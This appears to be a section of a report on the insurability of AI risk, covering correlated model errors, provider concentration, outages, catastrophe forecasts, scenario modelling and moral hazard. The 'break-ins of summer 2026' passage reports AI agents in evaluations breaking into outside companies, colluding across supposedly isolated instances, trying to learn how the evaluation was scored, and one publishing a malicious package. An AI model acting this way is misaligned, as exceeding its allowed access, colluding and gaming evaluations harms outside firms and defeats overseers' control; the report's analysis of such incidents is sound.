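Loss databases mostly record events one company at a time, so they are little help in estimating how often a single AI failure would produce claims from thousands of companies. Researchers have studied this more directly by giving many models the same questions and counting how often the models make the same mistakes. Several outages and break-ins also give some idea of how far one failure can spread.

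### Shared mistakes

If all of an insurer's customers use the same model, they share its faults, but their losses could be largely independent if they use different models that fail in different ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer in 42 percent of their joint errors, against 13 percent at random.

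Changing provider made little difference. In the 71-model data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. In the 349-model data, the gap was about 7 points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so errors may overlap more as customers move to better models.

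Two models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking every question five times, and for each pair used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On the paper's scale, 0 means that two models share wrong answers no more often than this baseline predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The average was about 0.14, and it fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity was roughly how much one model's writing helped a file-compression program to shorten another's.

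These results suggest that choosing a very different model gives a customer some protection from shared failures, but does not make the models' failures independent. The corrected score also leaves out cases where every model gives the same bad advice because the mistake is tempting. Insurers care about these cases because the resulting claims are just as correlated as if the models had copied one another.

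The same pattern appears in professional work. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4 percent of verdicts, but would have agreed on 66.8 percent if their failures had been independent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.2, though 32 cases are too few for a precise figure. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture.

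In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A law firm that checks one model's work with another therefore gets less protection from errors than it may expect.

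*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two AI answers is better. On one benchmark, errors by leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights. Models with largely different errors are therefore available, but the open models were less accurate on that benchmark, so a company might reasonably prefer a leading model.

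*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure is inflated because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception.

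### When every model is wrong

An insurer's worst year depends more on whether nearly all models fail together than on how pairs of models behave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed the same 16 questions in a set of 480 and the same 6 in a harder set of 200, or about 3 percent of each set.

A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer of these joint failures than occurred. The gap remained when the comparison included only one AI model per provider. The statistical model did not capture this tail dependence because it assumed normal dependence. The paper compares the error to one in modeling credit portfolios, where explaining extreme losses also requires a much higher correlation than explaining ordinary ones.

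The count rests on only 22 questions, so the true rates could plausibly range from about 1 to 6 percent. Some of the failures could also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong at once.

### Concentration and correlation

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen interviewed experts about the problem and published *The AI resilience challenge* on 23 November 2026. According to the summary in the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), the main finding is that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries.

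Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes two ways the researchers found that AI failures could strike many firms. They call it concentration when many firms rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, and correlation when separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. A company can reduce concentration by changing supplier, but that may do nothing about correlation. The researchers expect correlation to be harder to spot, since it may become apparent only when similar claims, complaints or lawsuits appear at unrelated companies.

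The researchers also sort AI risks by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. Existing policies can in principle cover the limited, well-understood losses at one end. The losses at the other end are systemic, and nobody can determine their causes and scale in advance.

This is informed opinion from 50 interviewees, 36 of whom were Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost, and Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that the framework contains no failure probabilities. The experiments on shared mistakes are stronger evidence for correlation, and the interviews help connect that evidence to insurance.

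Market concentration is easier to measure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. If customers were split in the same proportions and each used one provider, two customers chosen at random would have the same provider about 28 percent of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²).

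AI providers may also share a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run over 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) in *Cyber insurance unpacked*. A customer that uses two AI providers may find that both depend on the same data centres. According to the Banque de France's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, concentration and the uniformity of models are among five features of AI that might significantly amplify systemic risk in finance.

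### What shared outages have cost

The clearest example of one technical fault reaching many firms is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI. The security company released a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to the Zurich study cited by Cueto. The update hit airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day, so their losses were not independent.

Insurers nonetheless absorbed the losses from the outage easily. Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct cost to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent. CyberCube initially put insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Both estimates of insured losses are early, but they are a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars that the outage may have cost the US economy.

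Several things kept the insured loss down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so computers that were offline during that time never received it. Cyber policies often pay for business interruption only after a waiting period of eight hours or more, and some exclude failures that involve no attacker. Many of the affected companies had low limits or no cyber policy. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents.

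Outages at AI providers have been similar but milder. In December 2024 a new monitoring tool overloaded the systems that coordinate OpenAI's servers, and the company's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. The outage affected customers around the world at the same time, but a policy with an eight-hour waiting period would have paid them nothing. Currat and colleagues also note that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services each had a significant outage in 2025. These were separate events, so a customer that could switch between clouds had some protection.

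An outage is probably the least dangerous kind of shared failure, because customers notice it immediately and can stop work or use something else. A model that keeps running but gives worse answers could do damage for weeks before anyone connects the cases. Providers can change a model without telling customers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of eligibility rules and found that its accuracy rose from 89.7 percent in March 2026 to 98.5 percent in April, although its name had not changed and Anthropic had announced no new version. That change improved results on this task, but a harmful one could reach every customer using the same model name just as quickly.

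### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

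One evaluation produced hundreds of misbehaving agents, but they concentrated on one outside company, Hugging Face. An insurer would worry most about the agents' cooperation. Copies of a model share its faults even without cooperating, and an insurer that priced 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate chances of a small loss would overlook the possibility that they act together. Hugging Face also supplies many other firms. Agents with a different aim might have tried to tamper with the models it distributes, and the losses could then have spread to its users. METR studied the agents' behaviour rather than the cost of the break-in, so its findings do not include a loss figure that insurers could use to set prices.

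Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model put a malicious package in a public software repository. A single error could therefore have caused losses at every company that installed the package.

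CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report that two more developers, Meta and Google, confirmed similar incidents. All four developers had to explain a break-in within a few months, though an insurer covering them might have expected their accidents to be rare and unrelated.

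The models may share a flaw, but all these incidents happened in tests, so the developers may instead have been running similar tests with similar weaknesses in how they isolated the models. Either explanation is bad for pooling, since a common testing practice links developers' losses just as a common technical flaw would. Each incident seems to have had few victims, so the incidents are better evidence of correlation between developers than between the thousands of firms that use their models.

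### From shared errors to shared claims

Experiments measure whether two models fail on the same question, but an insurer needs to know whether two customers will claim in the same year. Suppose AI systems in every hospital miss the same rare fracture. Patients with that fracture come to different hospitals on different days, so the insurer receives a steady flow of extra claims. It may have set its premiums too low, but it can raise them at the next renewal.

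The claims would arrive together only if something exposed all the hospitals at once. An attacker might exploit the shared weakness, or a successful lawsuit might lead hundreds of earlier patients to sue. A high error correlation therefore makes accumulation possible, but its size depends on the trigger.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect on firms. They simulated employers that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so some of the agreement between models was justified. But if the rejections were discriminatory, the same people could bring claims against all 20 employers,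 even though each had chosen its own model.

Customers also differ in ways that should make them less likely to suffer losses at the same time. They give models different instructions and tools, run different versions, and use them for tasks from drafting emails to approving loans. Tieman and Markou tested models without these additions and note that memory, tools and communication between agents could either increase or reduce the overlap in errors. A company that keeps last month's version of a model also avoids a bad update, at least for a while.

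Many firms have a person check the model's work, which should prevent a large share of losses. However, checks do not diversify an insurer's risk as using different models does. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each model has a 5 percent annual chance of a serious fault that affects all its users. The table compares customers who all use one model with customers divided evenly among ten models whose faults are independent. In each case, customers have either no check or one with a 99 percent chance of catching a fault, independently of other customers' checks.

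| Customers' models | Human check | Average claims a year | Claims in the worst year in 200 | Bad year compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | None | 500 | 10,000 | 20 times |
| One shared model | Catches 99% | 5 | About 100 | About 20 times |
| Ten independent models | None | 500 | 3,000 | 6 times |
| Ten independent models | Catches 99% | 5 | About 30 | About 6 times |

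The checks prevent 99 percent of claims, which makes the worst year far less expensive. But they reduce the average loss by the same proportion, so the insurer still needs as much capital for each dollar of pure premium. Only using a variety of models lowers that ratio. Because real models share errors, the benefit of using ten would be smaller than in the table.

The example also overstates how much the checks would help, because an error convincing enough to fool one reviewer will probably fool others. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases across five subject areas already resembled those of the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Five data points are weak evidence, but they are consistent with models having learned some of their biases from people. Spiro found no clear sign that the models then influenced people's forecasts, but the sample was too small to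 rule out a modest effect, and the forecasters were unusually skilled.

None of this research measures the correlation between insured losses from AI failures. To estimate it, an insurer would need claims records that show which model and version each customer was using, when the fault began, and whether a check failed. It would also need to combine claims from different kinds of policy, and the records would have to cover at least one serious shared failure. Until such records exist, an insurer can infer from the experiments that its customers' losses are probably not independent, but it cannot tell whether the correlation in its portfolio is 0.001 or 0.1.

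## Forecasts, scenario models and experiments with underwriters

Insurers need an annual probability of loss to calculate a pure premium, but neither past losses nor tests of AI models provide one for a catastrophe. An insurer could instead ask forecasters, model an imagined disaster, or accept a vague estimate and charge more because of it.

### Two urns

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, which economists now often call ambiguity. Gen Re applied the distinction to AI in 2026, using two urns borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. One is clear and holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so a bet that pays $100 on amber is worth $5 on average. The other is frosted and also holds 20 marbles, but nobody can see how many are amber, so the chance of drawing one could be anything from 0 to 1. Gen Re compares much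 of the tail of AI risk to the frosted urn, including the failure of a foundation model on which many systems depend. An insurer's model will still produce a figure for such an event, but from an assumed distribution that nobody has estimated.

The bet on the frosted urn can be priced, although Gen Re concludes that it can't. Someone with no reason to expect either colour could treat them as equally likely and value the bet at $50. Ellsberg observed in 1961 that many people are reluctant to do this. If the clear urn holds ten marbles of each colour, they would rather bet on it than on the frosted urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this preference, because anyone who thinks amber is the rarer colour in the frosted urn should prefer to bet on blue there. But most of them would presumably bet on the frosted urn at a discount. An insurer takes the other side of the bet,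 so its equivalent of a discount is a higher premium.

### What forecasters expect

The best recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters saw a one in four chance that it happens by 2031 and an even chance that it happens by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from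 cyberattacks.

This event only partly matches what an insurer would call a catastrophe. Fifty deaths could lead to hundreds of millions of dollars in claims, but an AI failure that cost businesses $20 billion and killed nobody would not meet the event's definition.

The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put its probability at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median for 2030 was 0.08 percent assuming slow progress and 1 percent assuming rapid progress. For 2050, the medians were 1 and 5 percent respectively.

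The institute also puts these questions to four leading AI models. In September 2026, their median forecast was 0.47 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050, with individual forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July, but nobody can yet score a forecast about 2050.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got much higher figures. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing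 such an outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, and a 12 percent chance with pragmatic safety measures.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Multiplying the panel's medians gives roughly a 15 percent chance by 2031 of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Without new safety measures, at least four of Saeri and colleagues' 24 risks each have a higher figure than that, even though their threshold for deaths was a million. This may be partly because they counted intangible harms. They also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, rather than medians. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn against reading them as the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

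The results of earlier surveys also depend on who answers and how researchers summarise the answers. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament on existential and catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that different wordings can produce substantially different results, and that surveys may attract researchers optimistic about AI's potential.

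Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This suggests giving more weight to the panel's answers for rapid progress, which are five to twelve times as high as those for slow progress up to 2050, though it doesn't mean that forecasters' estimates of catastrophe are too low.

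### What the disagreement does to a premium

Suppose an insurer sells a contract that pays $1 billion if the event in the forecast happens anywhere in the world during the year. Spreading each probability evenly over its period gives these pure premiums:

| Event and forecaster | Probability | Average chance per year | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050, public | 35% | 1.7% | $17 million |
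| Same event, experts | 62% | 3.9% | $39 million |
| Same event, superforecasters | 70% | 4.8% | $48 million |
| Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by late 2030, with safety measures | 12% | 2.5% | $25 million |
| Same event, without new measures | 21% | 4.6% | $46 million |
| Over 10% of people killed by 2030, experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 0.02% | $0.2 million |
| Same event, rapid progress | 1% | 0.2% | $2 million |

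For the smallest event, the highest premium is less than three times the lowest. An insurer could accept that range, since a loading for ambiguity could cover much of the difference. For the largest event, the death of a tenth of humanity, the premium varies more than tenfold with the speed of AI progress, though the contract would be worthless after such an event.

These are medians, but a pure premium is an average. If nine experts put the annual chance of an event at 0.5 percent and a tenth puts it at 20 percent, the median is 0.5 percent but the mean is 2.45 percent. An insurer that trusted all ten equally would have to charge $24.5 million for the contract instead of $5 million. The premium therefore depends mostly on whether the insurer believes the tenth expert. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts accounted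 for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. An insurer that relied on a single expert would therefore remove only about half of the variation.

Spreading a forecast evenly over several years can also mislead, because most policies last a year and the forecasters expect the danger to grow. The four AI models' estimate of 0.47 percent by 2030 averages about 0.1 percent a year, but their median estimate for the next 12 months was 0.01 percent. An insurer that charged the average rate today would charge about ten times the models' estimate for the coming year.

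The larger difficulty is that these forecasts are for the whole world, while an insurer pricing a developer's liability policy also needs the chance that this developer's model is the one involved and the chance that a court holds the developer responsible. None of these surveys covered either probability. Suppose the worldwide chance is 3.9 percent a year, the developer accounts for a fifth of it, and a resulting claim against the developer has a 10 to 50 percent chance of success. The annual chance of a successful claim is then between 0.08 and 0.39 percent, and the pure premium for a $1 billion limit is between $0.8 million and $3.9 million.

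### Building a disaster on paper

Insurers already sell cover for rare disasters and use scenario models to estimate the cost. These models have four steps, which can be illustrated with invented numbers for a faulty update to a foundation model.

The modeller first describes the event, here an update that makes an AI model unreliable for three days. The modeller then estimates exposure by counting how many of the insurer's 10,000 customers depend on the AI model; 2,000 use it, and 1,200 of those cannot trade normally without it. To estimate damage, the modeller assumes that each of the 1,200 loses $50,000 a day and that the policy pays after the first day, so the insurer owes $100,000 per customer, or $120 million in all. Finally, the modeller assigns the event a probability. If such an update happens once in 50 years on average, the expected cost is $2.4 million a year. A full analysis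 repeats these steps for many events and adds up the results.

An insurer can check the exposure against its customers' contracts and the damage against their accounts, but it has no similar check on the probability. If the true annual chance could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 percent, the expected annual cost could be anywhere from $0.6 million to $9.6 million, however carefully the modeller has estimated the exposure and damage.

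*The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling's article for the American Academy of Actuaries, applies a model of this kind to six extreme cyber events. The article summarises a 2023 paper he wrote with Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco. Their method, the dynamic inoperability input-output model, comes from the study of natural disasters. It starts with the share of output that each sector initially loses, calculates the resulting losses in sectors that depend on it, and tracks all the sectors until they recover.

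A simplified example shows why recovery time matters. Suppose telecommunications companies produce $1 billion of services a day and an attack cuts this by 40 percent, or $400 million. The rest of the economy produces $60 billion a day and loses 1 percent of it, or $600 million, because of the network disruption. The total loss is $1 billion a day, 60 percent of which falls on companies that were not attacked. The attack therefore costs $3 billion if the disruption lasts three days and $14 billion if it lasts two weeks.

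These are the model's estimates for the United States:

| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Failure of a cloud provider | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion |
| Attack on internet backbone providers | $1.5 billion |
| Disabled city government systems | $23.3 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6 billion to $34.8 billion |
| Coordinated attack on several sectors | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion |
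| Attack on hospitals | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion |

Eling judges the losses to be generally "within the realm of insurability". He compares the largest, 0.3 percent of US GDP, with the losses from Hurricane Katrina (about $125 billion) and the 2011 Japanese tsunami ($210 billion), both of which insurers and reinsurers covered at least in part.

This is good evidence that an extreme cyberattack need not be too large for the insurance industry as a whole. All but the worst hospital case fall below $50 billion, Trout and colleagues' threshold for societal-scale losses. But the estimates may be low. The model's highest estimate for a cloud failure is $1.26 billion, while the CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. That was a different kind of failure, and staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, but slow recovery is what makes these losses hard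 to predict.

Eling's comparison also concerns the size of losses, but setting a premium requires their probability too. If the annual chance of the hospital attack is between 0.1 and 5 percent, the expected loss is between $6.2 million and $3.1 billion a year. This range is 500-fold because the tenfold uncertainty about damage multiplies the fiftyfold uncertainty about frequency. Policy limits reduce the uncertainty about damage but not the uncertainty about frequency.

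Researchers have tried to estimate the missing probability for AI misuse, though so far they have relied mainly on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models might help someone make a biological weapon. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

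The experts' forecasts may be no better than those in other surveys, but they are useful because they depend on conditions an insurer can check, such as whether a model has passed the test and whether a developer has installed the safeguards. On the $1 billion contract, the forecasts would justify a pure premium of $3 million before the models pass the test, $15 million once they pass, and $4 million if the safeguards and the screening are then in place. The insurer could write those terms into the policy in advance, which would give the developer a reason to install the safeguards.

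### Asking the whole industry

A single insurer's scenarios reflect its own customers and imagination. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government run an annual exercise for AI like the one it runs for terrorism. Under a law passed in 2002, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Each year the Treasury Department publishes a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the market have had to answer, and at least 90 percent do.

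In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Each insurer estimates its total loss, how much of it falls within its deductible, and how much the government would have to pay. An earlier scenario modelled an attack on nuclear power plants, and the total exceeded $240 billion.

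Carpenter and colleagues argue that this exercise is cheap, at $4 million to $7 million a year for the whole programme, and reaches far more companies than private exercises do. They cite an estimate that it reached more than 700 insurers in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. They accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off other catastrophes, so the scenarios could be too large for the format. But they argue that a bioweapon or a cyberattack would do kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, whether or not AI played a part.

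That seems right for estimating the damage. If every insurer had to estimate its losses from the same faulty model update, it would have to find out which of its customers used the model, and the Treasury could see how much of the loss fell on the same few reinsurers. But the Treasury asks for losses and not for probabilities, so the exercise covers the first three steps of a scenario model but not the fourth. The recovery of the terrorism insurance market also doesn't show that the exercise made the risk easier to price, because the government had promised to share the losses since 2002 and the annual exercise began only in 2016.

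A few months earlier, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) proposed a version that does include probabilities in *Dark Speculation*. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its cost and its chance of happening over a given period. The organisers combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result, and commission another story. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make from available ingredients, makes five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people before the system closes.

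Each story adds λξ to the expected annual loss, where λ is the event's estimated annual rate and ξ is its average cost. An analyst who never takes part might still think of a fraction π of these disasters, and would underestimate the total by (1 − π)λξ. For example, a set of stories with a combined rate of 1 percent a year and an average cost of $10 billion adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who would have anticipated 30 percent of that misses $70 million.

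Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, which make the result less precise, but they assume that these errors cancel out on average. Underwriters who read the same story and use the same models could easily all be wrong in the same direction, and they would have no actual catastrophe to check their estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the average loss is finite, which is in doubt for a fat-tailed risk.

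Detailed scenarios also make it harder to estimate the probability an insurer needs. The chance of a nerve agent attack on twenty particular subway cars on a particular morning is practically zero, but an insurer needs the chance of any similar attack. Someone has to decide how many variations one scenario represents, and that decision may affect the premium more than the underwriters' judgments do. Detail is more useful for estimating damage and for identifying where someone could have stopped the attack.

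Even a long series of stories would leave out disasters that nobody has thought of. Knight's uncertainty concerns the probability of an event people can describe, but Carpenter and colleagues think that some of the possible events involving AI are themselves unknown. They acknowledge that the exercise could make analysts overconfident about the events it misses. An insurer that leaves such events out of its estimate will still have to pay for them unless the policy covers only named causes.

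### How underwriters price vague odds

Probabilities for an AI catastrophe will be vague whatever their source, and experts will disagree about them. To study how insurance professionals respond to such uncertainty, researchers have given them the same risk with either a precise or an uncertain probability and compared the premiums they would charge.

Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros reported in 1993 that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers all wanted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous. In a related study, published with Mark Spranca in 1995, they sent questionnaires to 896 underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies, and 171 people at 43 companies replied. Some priced earthquake cover for a factory, some priced cover for a leaking underground storage tank, and some priced a risk with no context. When both the probability and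 the size of the loss were uncertain, the average premium was between 1.43 and 1.77 times the premium for the same risk with precise figures. The increase was smaller when only one was uncertain.

Underwriters would probably raise premiums more for an AI catastrophe. In experiments that Hogarth and Kunreuther published in 1989, aversion to ambiguity was strongest for unlikely losses. It was also stronger among people setting a price for an insurer than among people buying cover, so ambiguity widens the gap between the insurer's price and what the customer will pay.

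In a 2007 study, Laure Cabantous asked 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries to price risks under two kinds of ambiguity. Experts may agree only on a range for the probability, or different groups of experts may give different precise figures. The actuaries charged more in both cases than for a known probability, and they charged most when the experts disagreed. Cabantous, Denis Hilton, Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan repeated the comparison with American insurers in 2011 and found that they also charged more for ambiguous risks. The insurers charged more for conflicting estimates than for an agreed range when covering floods and hurricanes, but less when covering house fires.

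Forecasts of AI catastrophe look more like the conflicting case, because one group of experts gives an estimate many times higher than another's and each group can defend its number. If underwriters think of AI as more like a hurricane than a house fire, a survey in which experts agreed on a range might lower premiums, even if the range was wide.

The experiments support the claim that ambiguity makes insurance more expensive, and they count against the claim that it makes pricing impossible. Professionals without a firm probability still named a premium, usually less than twice the ordinary one. But the experiments are weak evidence about AI. Underwriters who are asked for a premium in a questionnaire may name one even if they would decline the business at work, and four-fifths of those in the 1995 study did not reply. The respondents had no money at stake. They also had figures to start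 from, such as a best estimate or a few experts' estimates, whereas an underwriter of AI catastrophes would first have to decide whose figures to use.

For a very large policy, the effect of ambiguity on the price also depends on the capital charge. A stand-alone policy with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 billion claim has, as before, a pure premium of $10 million and a capital charge of about $100 million. Multiplying only the pure premium by 1.77, the highest ratio in the experiments, raises the total by 7 percent, from $110 million to about $118 million. An underwriter who applied the same ratio to the whole price would charge about $195 million.

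Ambiguity can matter much more if the insurer holds only the capital that regulators require. Under the one-year-in-200 rule, an insurer with this policy alone needs enough capital to pay the full $1 billion if the annual chance of a claim is 0.6 percent, but almost nothing beyond its premium if the chance is 0.4 percent. The price before expenses would be about $105 million at 0.6 percent and $4 million at 0.4 percent. No survey of AI experts is precise enough to distinguish between those two probabilities. A prudent insurer would hold the capital in either case, so it would need a customer willing to pay for that capital.

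## Studies of moral hazard among insured firms

An insurer that has settled on the probability of a claim also has to consider how its policy might change that probability. Suppose a developer can spend $5 million a year on precautions that cut the annual chance of a $1 billion claim from 2 percent to 1 percent. If it has no insurance and enough money to pay the claim, the precautions save it $10 million a year on average and are worth buying. With full cover at a fixed premium, the developer would still have to pay $5 million for the precautions, but the insurer would receive the $10 million saving.

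### Restoring the incentive

Deductibles and co-payments both restore care by reducing how much of a loss is insured. With a $100 million deductible, the precautions would save the developer only $1 million a year, so it still wouldn't buy them. A co-payment, under which the customer pays a fixed share of every loss, would work only if that share were more than half.

An insurer that can observe the precautions has better options. It can lower the premium by $10 million for a developer that takes them, which leaves the developer $5 million better off with its cover intact. It can also make the precautions a condition of the policy, inspect for them, and decline to renew if the developer drops them. Refusing to pay a claim is a harsher penalty, but under a liability policy it may hurt the victims most, since they could then collect only from the developer.

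All of this depends on what the insurer can observe. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that cyber insurers see only part of what their customers do to prevent attacks. It suggests that the insurer or a security company could take over prevention for small firms, and that contracts could reward larger firms for preventing attacks themselves.

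Monitoring by car insurers can make drivers safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer once the tracking started.

### Which developers would buy

Safer drivers were the ones who volunteered, which also shows how monitoring can reduce adverse selection. Without monitoring, a small market could unravel quickly. Suppose four of five developers each have a 0.5 percent annual chance of a $1 billion claim, and the fifth has a 5 percent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each one $14 million a year to cover expected claims. If two of the safer developers leave, it must charge the other three $20 million each, and if all four leave, it must charge the last one $50 million.

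The largest companies could easily leave the commercial insurance market, because many already own a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive has little independence and no other customers, so it would put almost no outside pressure on the developer that owns it.

Selection can also leave an insurer with customers who are safer than average, because people who worry about natural disasters tend both to buy more insurance and to take more precautions. Overconfident founders might do neither. Their absence would keep the insurer's claims down, but the developers most in need of supervision would be uninsured. Researchers have mostly studied this pattern in individuals, and it may not hold for companies.

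### A small chance of a large loss

A deductible can do more harm than good if the customer can trade the probability of a loss against its size. Zeckhauser (1995), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, gives the example of a company that owns a contaminated waste site. The company can clean up the site for 100, or leave it and accept a 20 percent chance of a leak costing 1,000. Leaving the waste has an expected cost of 200, so an uninsured company should clean up.

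Now suppose the company has a policy with a deductible of 200 and a 10 percent co-payment above that. A leak would cost the company 280, so leaving the waste would cost it only 56 on average. The policy probably doesn't pay for a clean-up before anything has leaked. The company therefore leaves the waste, and the insurer can expect to pay 144.

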